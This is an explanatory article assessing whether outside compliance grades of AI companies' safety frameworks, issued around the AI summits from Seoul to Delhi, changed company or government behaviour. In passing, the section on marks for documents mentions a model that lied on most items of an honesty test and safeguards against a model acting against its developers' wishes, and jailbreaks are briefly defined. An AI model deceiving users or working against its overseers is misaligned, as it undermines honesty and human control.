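# Effects of Independent Compliance Grades on AI Companies and Summit Governments

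## The promises, the graders and what would count as an effect

Independent compliance grades are scores that outside groups give AI companies for how well they keep their safety promises. The practice developed alongside a series of international AI summits, the first of which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a policy for handling the most severe risks from its models before the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. The agreement did not appoint anyone to check whether they did. Several nonprofits and a group of academics began grading the companies, using letter grades and percentages. People disagree about whether those grades changed what any company or government did, and the question is hard to settle.

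### What the companies promised in Seoul

The promise is formally called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or the Seoul commitments for short. The two governments announced it on 21 May 2024, and AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China.

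The signatories' central promise was that each would publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks, "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". They also agreed on much of what the frameworks would contain. Each company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It would describe how it meant to keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. The framework would also include a pause commitment, meaning a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring the risk below the thresholds.

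The promise lets signatories keep details from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They may also change their approach over time if they publish the change and their reasons, so rewriting a framework does not in itself break the promise. The text contains no penalty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary agreements usually have no penalties and often no monitoring, and that a company can look responsible for signing one while changing nothing.

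France held its summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, so the companies' frameworks were due on 10 February. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argued in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the credibility of the whole summit series hinged on participants keeping the promises they had made at Bletchley and Seoul. Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, signed on 7 February, according to MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation. That brought the number of signatories to twenty and left the new ones three days to write a framework.

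India hosted the fourth summit in Delhi in February 2026. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had listed the dates as 19 and 20 February in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Unlike at Paris, no signatory owed a new document when the Delhi summit opened, because the Seoul text contains no date after Paris. This difference matters a good deal for judging the grades.

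### Five scorecards

The Seoul Commitment Tracker is the only scorecard devoted entirely to the Seoul promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, produced the tracker and announced the grades on 19 February 2025, eight days after the Paris summit closed. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade among the sixteen original signatories. Six companies got an F, and ten had missed at least one component of the promise. ITU gave the tally as six companies that had met the commitments in full, four in part, and six that had fallen short. Midas graded the substance of the policies as well as their existence, so a company could publish a framework and still be one of the ten that missed a component.

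SaferAI, a French nonprofit, released its first ratings earlier, on 2 October 2024. Chow (2024) reported them for *Time* in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. The researchers rated six companies from 0 to 5 on how they search their models for flaws, model threats and reduce risk. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2, and xAI lowest, with 0. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, presented the ratings as a stopgap until governments did such assessments themselves.

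On 17 July 2025 SaferAI issued a second round, with 65 criteria and a percentage scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account in December and scored twelve frameworks. A criterion that a framework never mentions gets 0%, and firm wording ("we will") scores higher than loose wording ("we may consider"). The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

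According to Stelling and colleagues, SaferAI's first round of grading covered everything a company had made public, including research papers, while the later scoring covers only the safety framework. A company's mark could therefore change between the rounds without any change in its conduct. Semafor's news item *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) nonetheless described the July round as the same analysis that SaferAI had run in October 2024. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, which then came third of the twelve. If SaferAI influenced G42, it may have done so as a drafter rather than as a grader.

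The AI Safety Index is the best known of the five and the broadest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it. A panel of outside experts reads evidence on each company and gives letter grades in six domains, from risk assessment to governance. *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024) announced the first edition, on six companies, on 11 December 2024. The second covered seven companies and came out on 17 July 2025, the same day as SaferAI's second round (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the third, on eight companies, on 2 December 2025. The fourth dates from 7 July 2026, when the news site Axios covered it in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

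The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the method of that fourth edition. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with no fixed weights inside a domain, and the institute averaged their marks. Only one indicator covers adherence to the Seoul commitments, which two of the nine companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. An overall grade therefore reflects a company's safety practices in general and is very weak evidence of whether it kept those commitments. The section on safety frameworks also uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, though the reviewers do their own scoring. Agreement between the two scorecards about frameworks is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had worked separately.

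AI Lab Watch is a smaller project by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who began it in April 2024 and last updated it on 15 September 2025. It also covers practice in general, giving companies percentage scores for their work to avert catastrophic risks. It began before the Seoul summit, so Stein-Perlman cannot have designed it around the promise. Scores can depend heavily on what the grader examines. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues, who read only the frameworks, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta 21%, because Meta's document was more explicit about threat scenarios and monitoring after release.

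The last scorecard grades a different set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, broke the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what they had themselves made public by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A zero on an indicator means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, and a company might have taken the step without disclosing it.

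| Scorecard | What the marks cover | Scale | Releases, and distance from the nearest summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Seoul promise itself | Letters | 19 February 2025 (8 days after Paris) |
| SaferAI ratings | Risk management in general in 2024; the text of safety frameworks since | 0 to 5, then 0 to 100% | 2 October 2024 (19 weeks before Paris); 17 July 2025 (22 weeks after Paris); December 2025 (about two months before Delhi); July 2026 (about five months after Delhi) |
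| AI Safety Index | Safety practice in general | Letters | 11 December 2024 (9 weeks before Paris); 17 July 2025 (22 weeks after Paris); 2 December 2025 (11 weeks before Delhi); 7 July 2026 (20 weeks after Delhi) |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practice in general | 0 to 100% | April 2024 (weeks before Seoul), with updates until 15 September 2025 (22 weeks before Delhi) |
| Scoring of the White House commitments | A separate promise, from 2023 | 0 to 100% | August 2025 (midway between Paris and Delhi) |

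Of the five, only the tracker was timed to a summit. The releases closest in time to the Delhi summit were the third AI Safety Index and SaferAI's paper, both from December 2025, and the index comes out every July and December regardless of summits.

### Four kinds of effect

The most obvious effect a grade could have is to get a company without a framework to publish one after a bad mark. Publication dates can rule out some cases, since a grade cannot have caused a document that was already out. The count also depends on what qualifies as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has twelve signatories with a framework and six without. The remaining two are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that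 runs on its devices. Anyone counting successes should decide how to classify these two before looking at which companies had been graded.

A grade could also get an existing framework revised. A revision counts only if it moves in the direction the grader wanted, because companies also weaken their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had grown weaker between versions, and noted that without a log of changes outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Their paper makes this effect easier to look for than the others, because it contains a score, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of 780 pairs of company and criterion. If a company later adopts a suggestion that nobody else was making, that is fairly good evidence of influence. Under the Seoul text, signatories should also give the public their reasons for changing their approach,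 so a company that acted on a grade had an obvious place to mention it.

Another possible effect is that a government uses the grades. The governments that matter most are the summit hosts (the UK, South Korea, France and India), which received the promises or inherited them. Use means acting on the grades, for example when a minister names the companies that failed, presses one of them in private, or writes a scorecard's criteria into a contract or a law. Being aware of the grades or citing them in a survey is not enough. ITU printed the tracker's tally in a report, but ITU is not a host government and its report doesn't oblige anyone to act.

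Finally, a low grade could make a company lose something it would otherwise have kept, such as customers, staff, investors or a contract. Bad press can lead to such a loss but is not itself one. The coverage listed with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) includes a France24 headline of 17 January 2025 that linked the companies' bad scores to the coming Paris summit. If a company's shares are traded, a researcher can test whether a headline like that hurt it by running an event study. This means estimating how the share price would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and checking for an unusual movement in the days after the grade.

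### Why "afterwards" does not mean "because"

Suppose a company gets a low grade in October and publishes a framework in February. What the company would have done by February if nobody had graded it is called the counterfactual. The effect of the grade is the difference between the counterfactual and what the company did. If twelve companies publish frameworks after low grades, and eleven would have done so anyway, the grades led to only one of the frameworks.

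When SaferAI gave xAI 0 out of 5 in October 2024, Campos told Chow he hoped the company would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could update the grade. But xAI had already promised in May to publish a framework by the Paris summit, which fell within those six months. We would expect a document from xAI in that period whether the grade had worked or the company was keeping its promise regardless of the grade.

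Overlaps like this will recur, because a summit that sets a deadline for companies also draws attention to their grades. Legal changes also make the effect of grades harder to isolate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California statute, SB 53, both now call for safety frameworks from large developers, so a company that revised its framework in 2025 or 2026 may have done so for legal reasons.

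Wang and colleagues faced the same gap in assessing the effect of the commitments themselves. They recommended that companies report publicly some months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they had acted differently because of it. Answering that requires a comparison with a world without the White House promise. Measuring the effect of the scorecards requires a narrower comparison, with a world that has the Seoul promise, the Paris deadline and the new laws but no grades.

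Comparing graded companies with ungraded ones gives a rough test, at best, of whether grades drive publication. Before the Paris deadline, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute had graded seven of the sixteen original signatories: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Neither had graded the other nine, which included Amazon, Microsoft and Naver. If grades do drive publication, the seven should have published more often than the nine, or sooner. But the institute picks companies largely for the capability of their models, and the strongest developers also have more staff, more public attention and, in some cases, a framework that predates any grade. Ungraded companies can also read their rivals' grades and act early to avoid a bad one, which would make the two groups look alike even if grading worked well.

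The same caution applies when grades seem to have failed. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The four might have retreated sooner, or further, without the grades, but nobody can observe what they would have done in that case either. Researchers have to look for evidence that fits one explanation much better than its rivals: a company's own account of why it acted, a revision that answers a grader's specific complaint, or a response that comes soon after a grade and far from any deadline.

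## The view that grades push companies to do better

The people who grade AI companies believe that the grades make companies behave better, even though a grader cannot fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, is probably the best-known advocate of this view. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) quotes him as saying that companies have an incentive to rush out products "even if they have the best intentions". A company that takes extra time over safety falls behind, and hardly any outsiders can tell that it was more careful than its rivals. Grades could at least let them see the difference. In the July 2025 edition of its index, the institute wrote that it aimed to strengthen incentives for responsible development by making companies' practices "more visible and comparable".

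Tegmark does not claim that grades are enough. He told Kulp that he wanted "an FDA for AI", a regulator that companies would have to convince before they could sell a model. He said companies have begun to take the index more seriously because no government standard exists.

SaferAI makes a more technical version of the argument. Many safety frameworks name a capability at which a model needs extra safeguards, but do not say how much risk the company is willing to accept. SaferAI argues that an outsider who finds the threshold too lax then has no figure to dispute. It marks companies down until they state one, and hopes this will start the kind of exchange that improved nuclear safety. Early estimates of reactor accident risk were poor, but once engineers had to produce them, critics could examine the methods and the estimates improved.

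Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, runs a tracker that measures companies against a promise they made themselves. A company can disagree with a grader about what good safety practice is, as Mistral did in July 2026 when it told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises open-source developers. Mistral would find it harder to disagree with the Seoul commitments, because it signed them.

### How a grade might change a company

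The simplest mechanism is embarrassment. A company sees its low grade in the news, worries about what customers or recruits will think, and fixes something. If this works, we should see companies change what the coverage criticised soon after it appears.

Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2024, though no grade was involved. In May, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's severance papers let it cancel the vested shares of former staff who disparaged the company. OpenAI removed the clauses, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after the press reports. The public copy dates from October 2024, two months before the institute released its first grades.

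The OpenAI case shows that exposure can get an AI company to change within months. But Vox had documents about one company and one clause, and a letter grade is much vaguer. Every company also does badly in the index, where none has ever scored above a C+. Reuters' *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) opened by naming Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta together as falling short, although Anthropic had come first and Meta sixth. That sentence gave readers no reason to think worse of Meta than of Anthropic.

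Even a company that would accept a poor grade if its rivals did worse could care about its rank. If companies compete for places, those near the bottom should copy the visible practices of those near the top, and scores should rise from one edition to the next. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions are the fairest to compare, because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved its score, from 1.10 to 1.32 on a scale where an A is 4.0, and it climbed from sixth place to fourth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell by less than a tenth of a point, too little to be meaningful. The other four fell by more, and xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. Some of the decline may come from the new indicators, which cover harmful incidents and military work, or from changes to the panel, which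 lost two reviewers and gained one. Even so, there is no sign in these scores that competition for rank is raising them.

A grade might also work by showing a company what to fix, without shaming anyone. The July 2025 edition listed steps that each company could take to raise its score with "relatively modest effort". If the lists work, companies should take those steps within an edition or two, including steps that nobody else was pressing them to take. The institute's recommendations on whistleblowing are a fair test of this.

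Grades may also help safety staff inside AI companies, who have to win arguments with colleagues who want to release a product sooner. A bad grade from a panel of well-known professors gives them something to show an executive. This would be the hardest mechanism to see from outside. Evidence for it would be an internal memo that cites a grade, a former employee's account of how a decision was made, or a company's explanation of a new policy.

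Finally, graders build up a record that other people can use, and journalists, at least, have used it. On 17 July 2025, the day the second index came out, Fortune (2025) cited it as an outside judgement of the industry in an article about xAI's failure to publish a safety report for its Grok 4 model. The Future of Life Institute also lists Semafor, NBC News, the LA Times and several other outlets that have featured its grades.

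If legislators also used the record, we would expect a bill, hearing or official analysis to cite a scorecard. The Future of Life Institute's own reports, however, draw on laws and official codes. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant provisions in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois law and the EU's code of practice, so they could see what the companies already had to do.

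### Who answered the survey

The institute most readily cites participation in its survey as evidence. Before each edition, it sends the companies a questionnaire about practices they do not usually disclose, such as outside testing of models before release and protections for whistleblowers. It publishes the answers in full and passes them to the reviewers. Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that companies had initially shown little or no interest in taking part, and that more than half now did. "It shows that they care," he said.

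The four editions give these counts:

| Edition | Questions | Companies graded | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 85 | 6 | 2: xAI, Zhipu | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
| July 2025 | 34 | 7 | 3: OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| December 2025 | 34 | 8 | 5: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta |
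| July 2026 | 35 | 9 | 5: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

These figures do not quite fit the December 2025 press release, in which Cumming wrote that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new participants. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), a table of the replies to the previous survey, lists responses from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Cumming's statement is accurate only if it means that the number of participants had reached five for the first time.

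The share of companies that answered rose from a third to 43% and then 63%, before falling to 56% in 2026, partly because the institute graded more companies. Of the six companies it has graded every time, two answered in the first round, three in the second, and five in each of the last two, with Meta replacing xAI among the five in 2026. All six have now answered at least once. None of the companies added later (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) has ever answered. So Tegmark is right that interest has grown, but the growth has been among the companies the institute has graded longest.

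The grades probably caused some of this growth. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta responded to the first survey only by pointing to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. Companies that did not engage lost one grade step in the section on transparency. OpenAI answered the next survey, and its grade for sharing information went from a D- to a B. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba to complete the survey, and Meta did so the next time. The questionnaire exists only because of the index, so no company would have answered it otherwise. But the institute also cut the survey from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition, which made it much less work and may have helped.

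A company can engage with the grades by answering the survey without changing anything else. xAI, the clearest example, answered the first three surveys. In 2024, when the Future of Life Institute asked whether an internal body reviewed decisions to release powerful models, xAI replied "Not E's style". It said it had no safety team yet, "but interviews starting". The institute gave xAI an F for risk assessment but a C for transparency, the highest mark of the six companies in that section, partly because xAI had supported a California safety bill. In July 2026 the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A company can also answer selectively. Z.ai counts as a participant in the last two editions but skipped the questions about whistleblowing both times.

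xAI's withdrawal is awkward for the view that grades draw companies in. It had received a D-, a D and another D, and then it stopped replying, which is what we might expect from a company that saw no benefit in taking part. There is another possible explanation. SpaceX confirmed that it was acquiring xAI in February 2026, and the institute sent out its survey on 20 April, so the new owner may simply have had other priorities.

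### The whistleblowing policies

In Kulp's December 2025 article, Tegmark cited Google as a company that had improved, pointing to its transparency about its whistleblower policy. These policies explain how employees can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them if they do. The institute wants companies to publish their policies because a private one can hide restrictive terms.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, among the seven companies it graded, had published its full policy. It recommended that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI do the same. Google had not answered the survey, so the institute judged the quality of its policy from public documents alone and gave it 1.54 out of 10.

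Google answered the next survey, which was due on 31 October 2025. In December the Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with completing the survey and with sharing details about its whistleblowing policy, but both credits were for the same act, since Google had shared the details in its survey answers. In the same edition, the institute wrote that Google DeepMind had no public-facing policy. Google, however, had ticked the box for a public policy and linked to its code of conduct, which tells employees how to raise concerns and promises them no retaliation. It added that it also had several internal policies.

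The institute's score for the quality of Google's policy rose from 1.54 to 4.9, but the policy had not necessarily improved. The institute gives zero points wherever it has no information, so a company can raise its score by describing rules it already had. Google's mark for protections specific to AI safety rose from 0.5 to 9. Its mark for how easily people can access the policy was 2 out of 10 in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute reported that Google DeepMind still had no public-facing policy.

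Tegmark's example is therefore weaker than it sounds, but the public did learn things from the survey that Google had not put in its code of conduct. For instance, Google said that its whistleblowing staff can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without asking for approval. Google probably would not have published that in October 2025 if nobody had asked. But the institute has to assume that companies' answers are true because it cannot verify them, and it had asked Google to publish the policy itself.

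Anthropic would have been a better example, although the outcome was not yet known when Tegmark spoke. It received the same recommendation in July 2025. The next survey asked any company with a private policy why it was private, and Anthropic replied that it expected "to share more publicly in the near future". By the summer of 2026 it had done so, with a public policy on reporting violations of its safety framework that included protections against retaliation. Its mark for accessibility rose from 0 to 10.

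The index's effect is hard to isolate because California's SB 53 became law in the same months. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous channel for their reports. The provisions that the institute cites do not require a company to publish its policy, so the index could still have made a difference. But the EU's code of practice lists publishing the policy on the company's website as an example of good practice, so the institute was not the only body suggesting it. Anthropic's reply to the survey does not mention the July recommendation, and the company may already have planned to publish.

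The other two companies did less. xAI told the institute in its 2024 answers that it would write up its whistleblower protections "soon", but it still had no public policy by July 2026. Meta had a policy that only the people it covered could read, and it said it was developing a procedure for reporting AI risks. The Future of Life Institute says the procedure will cover any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. That wording is almost identical to SB 53's, which suggests that Meta's lawyers were working from the statute.

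One of the four companies published its policy within a year of the recommendation, and it had other reasons to do so. The same list from July 2025 also asked every company to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which would take far more than modest effort. A year later the reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the best mark in that part of the index had risen from a D to a D+. If the lists have any influence, it is probably on the items that take less effort.

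### Discussions inside the companies

Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He was talking about the survey rather than the grades, and a questionnaire could plausibly have this effect. The institute sends each company a link that employees can share, so people from several departments may have to agree on the answers. An employee who has to explain why a policy is secret may find that there is no good reason. Anthropic's answer about its whistleblowing policy could have come out of a discussion like that.

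But Axios did not report which company Tegmark had in mind, who took part in the discussions or what they decided. The article quotes no employee confirming the claim, and the only graded company it quotes, Mistral, objected to the grading. Kulp's article also relies on Tegmark alone for the claim that companies take the index more seriously. He may well have heard this from people at the companies, who would have reasons not to say so publicly but also reasons to be polite to someone who grades them.

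Tegmark has an obvious interest in the index appearing to work. But his institute also campaigns for binding regulation, and the case for that is stronger if voluntary pressure fails. His testimony is therefore somewhat more credible than a grader's praise for his own grades usually is, but it is still second-hand. A safety employee's account of a meeting in which a grade changed a decision would be much better evidence, as would a company's statement that it had rewritten a policy because of a grader's criticism.

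The Future of Life Institute does not always credit its own grades when companies improve. In July 2026, it reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, and it linked the changes to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

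## The view that deadlines, laws and competition matter more, and that grades can misfire

Sceptics of the scorecards would attribute most of the companies' improvements to investors, rivals, summit deadlines and laws, and they think letter grades add little to these pressures. Critics also worry that when grades do influence a company, they may push it in the wrong direction. The two criticisms are slightly at odds, since grades can't do much harm if companies ignore them.

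### Investors and rivals

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made the argument about money in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. They wrote that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article for The Midas Project, Gallagher credits them with predicting what has happened since.

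Hermle and Leicht argue that only large technology companies and a few very big investors can pay to train a leading model, and that these backers need a return. If Microsoft had good reason to believe that OpenAI would refuse, out of concern for the world, to release a model that Microsoft had spent billions on, paying for it would be imprudent and might even breach Microsoft's duty to shareholders. Microsoft could fund a less scrupulous developer instead. Hermle and Leicht conclude that a company that wants to stay at the front has to convince its backers that it will put profit first, whatever its founders believe. Their main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then took him back after Microsoft came close to taking most of the company's staff and computing power.

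Hermle and Leicht accepted that profit and safety often go together, because customers want reliable products. But profit and safety conflict when being first is worth more than being careful, and a framework then binds the company only for as long as its leaders want it to. One hope was that the public would punish a company that abandoned its framework, which is roughly the hope behind the scorecards. Hermle and Leicht doubted this, noting that Meta had no framework at all and had faced neither serious scrutiny nor any harm to its AI business.

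The Meta example was weaker than it looked. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments in May and still had seven months to write a framework, and METR now lists it among the companies that have one. But this hardly affects the argument. Hermle and Leicht expected even a company that cared only about profit to publish a framework, because doing so eases demands for regulation. They predicted that companies would not keep to a framework once it became expensive.

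### Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge

Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February 2026, when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it slowed down while its rivals did not, less careful developers would take the lead. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to say it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force it to pause.

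Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has described how that incentive worked inside Anthropic. He had helped METR devise the first frameworks of this kind in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. The policy's next thresholds required safeguards that could withstand hackers working for a state. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or coming close to it. An employee who concluded that a model had reached a threshold would in effect be halting the company's main business while competitors continued. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements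 as a result, but he had been pressing for a change since February 2025.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

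Kaplan's remark would be weak evidence by itself, because any executive who drops a promise would rather blame competitors. Karnofsky's account is more persuasive because he admits that the old policy gave Anthropic's own staff a motive to underrate the danger of its models, which a company would hardly invent to look good. None of his reasons involves an outside grade. Anthropic came first in most of the scorecards, but nothing in his account suggests that its rank, or the prospect of losing it, affected the decision.

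Karnofsky's account partly supports the graders. He believes the old policy got Anthropic to build much stronger defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and it got done largely because everyone knew that the company had set the goal publicly and that its leaders cared about it. So public targets can change what a company does, at least when it can meet them. Much like the graders, he also expects outsiders to compare companies' risk reports, and thinks this will push companies that compare poorly to improve if the public is worried enough about AI.

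Gallagher, writing from the graders' side, thinks Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone", not because the requirements themselves were flawed. She and Karnofsky agree that competition made the policy hard to keep. She would impose such rules on every company by law. Karnofsky would also welcome strong regulation, but he does not think a company should bind itself to pause in the meantime.

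### Deadlines and laws

A summit deadline can explain much of what might be credited to grades. In the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024), John McDermid, who directs its Centre for Assuring Autonomy, mentions a November 2024 conference in Berkeley, led by the UK's AI Safety Institute, on progress on the Seoul commitments. It included presentations on the frameworks that the major developers were preparing. The Future of Life Institute released its first grades the following month. SaferAI had published ratings in October, but a company with a framework to discuss in November had probably started work on it before those ratings came out.

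Laws have since replaced the summit as the main source of deadlines. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher thinks is far too little to deter a company like OpenAI, which she values at $730 billion. Anthropic's revenue was by then approaching $20 billion a year, or more than $1 million every half hour. If a $1 million fine is too small to matter, a bad grade would have to cost a company much more than that in lost customers or staff to have an effect.

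However, companies may obey a statute for reasons other than the fine. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and released it shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher says it is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. But the law is clearly the reason the document exists, and it is hard to find a similarly clear case of a grade prompting a company to act.

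### The end of AI Lab Watch

A grade can't put pressure on anyone if hardly anybody reads it. On the day the companies signed the Seoul commitments, Stein-Perlman wrote in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024) that part of him thought the promise was amazing. But he complained that people paid "almost no attention" to what existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them, and mostly discussed which companies had one. In that situation, a company benefits almost as much from publishing a weak framework as a good one.

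He had launched AI Lab Watch the month before, partly to change this. In 2024 he told a reader that his original goal had involved getting attention, and that he had realised some weeks earlier that the site was not on track to do so. He expected someone else to build a simpler scorecard for a wider audience soon, and the Future of Life Institute did so that December. He rebuilt his own in 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September.

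Stein-Perlman gave no reason for stopping in the notice on his site, which says only that he may return or hand the project to someone else, so it does not show that he lost faith in grading. His last newsletter, *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), argued that strong regulation was not under consideration and that all the leading American AI companies opposed it. He now researches where philanthropists should give their money, and the ordinary charities he has recommended include The Midas Project, a watchdog that takes no money from the industry. He would probably not recommend it if he had decided that watching companies was useless. AI Lab Watch was also one person's unfunded project. Its failure to get attention suggests that a detailed scorecard does not reach the public without help, but it is weak evidence about an index that comes with a press release and a panel of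 professors.

### Marks for documents

Graders mostly work from what companies publish, so they may reward good writing more than good conduct. Gallagher describes two cases in which a company's conduct did not match its published framework. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that clearly ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards to stop the model acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI conceded in its report on the model that its measures might not meet the required standard, and the company said the framework's wording was ambiguous. SaferAI's later ratings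 cover only the text of the frameworks, so they could not have reflected either case.

The Midas Project has a partial answer to this. It also keeps a public log, called Watchtower, of companies that change or break their safety policies, and both cases are in it. Outsiders could accuse xAI of breaking its limit only because xAI had published one. But Gallagher concedes that checking a company against its own rules proves little if the rules are weak. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance document, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to comply with. She would rather have an independent body write the standards under a regulator's supervision, as happens with accounting rules in the United States.

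Graders may also reward the kind of promise that Karnofsky came to regret. SaferAI gives higher marks for firm wording and wants companies to state how much risk they accept. A company seeking those marks could commit to targets that it can't meet, and its staff would then face the pressure that Karnofsky described. SaferAI replies that nobody can dispute a threshold that is too vague to be wrong. Karnofsky would agree that goals should be public and specific, but he would set only goals that the company has a realistic chance of achieving.

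### Yardsticks that do not fit

Mistral, which received a failing grade in July 2026, objects that the AI Safety Index does not suit its business. It releases its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run a copy. Mistral told Axios that the businesses using its models decide how to adapt them and can add the safety controls their setting requires. A company like OpenAI runs its models on its own servers and can block a customer who misuses them. Mistral can't earn marks for blocking misuse this way because it has no means of cutting off someone who already has a copy. It also said that letting "a handful of companies" decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

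Readers of AI Lab Watch raised the same problem in 2024. Some of its criteria, such as checking customers' identities, cannot be enforced consistently on a model that anyone can download. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw but thought fixing it would not change any company's score at the time.

Axios did not report a reply from the Future of Life Institute. An obvious one is that customers who can add safety controls to an open model can also remove them, which gives a grader concerned about catastrophic misuse good reason to lower the grade. Many of the index's indicators are also unrelated to open weights. Mistral could have published a whistleblowing policy or answered the survey without changing how it releases models, so its objection may explain part of its grade but is unlikely to explain all of it.

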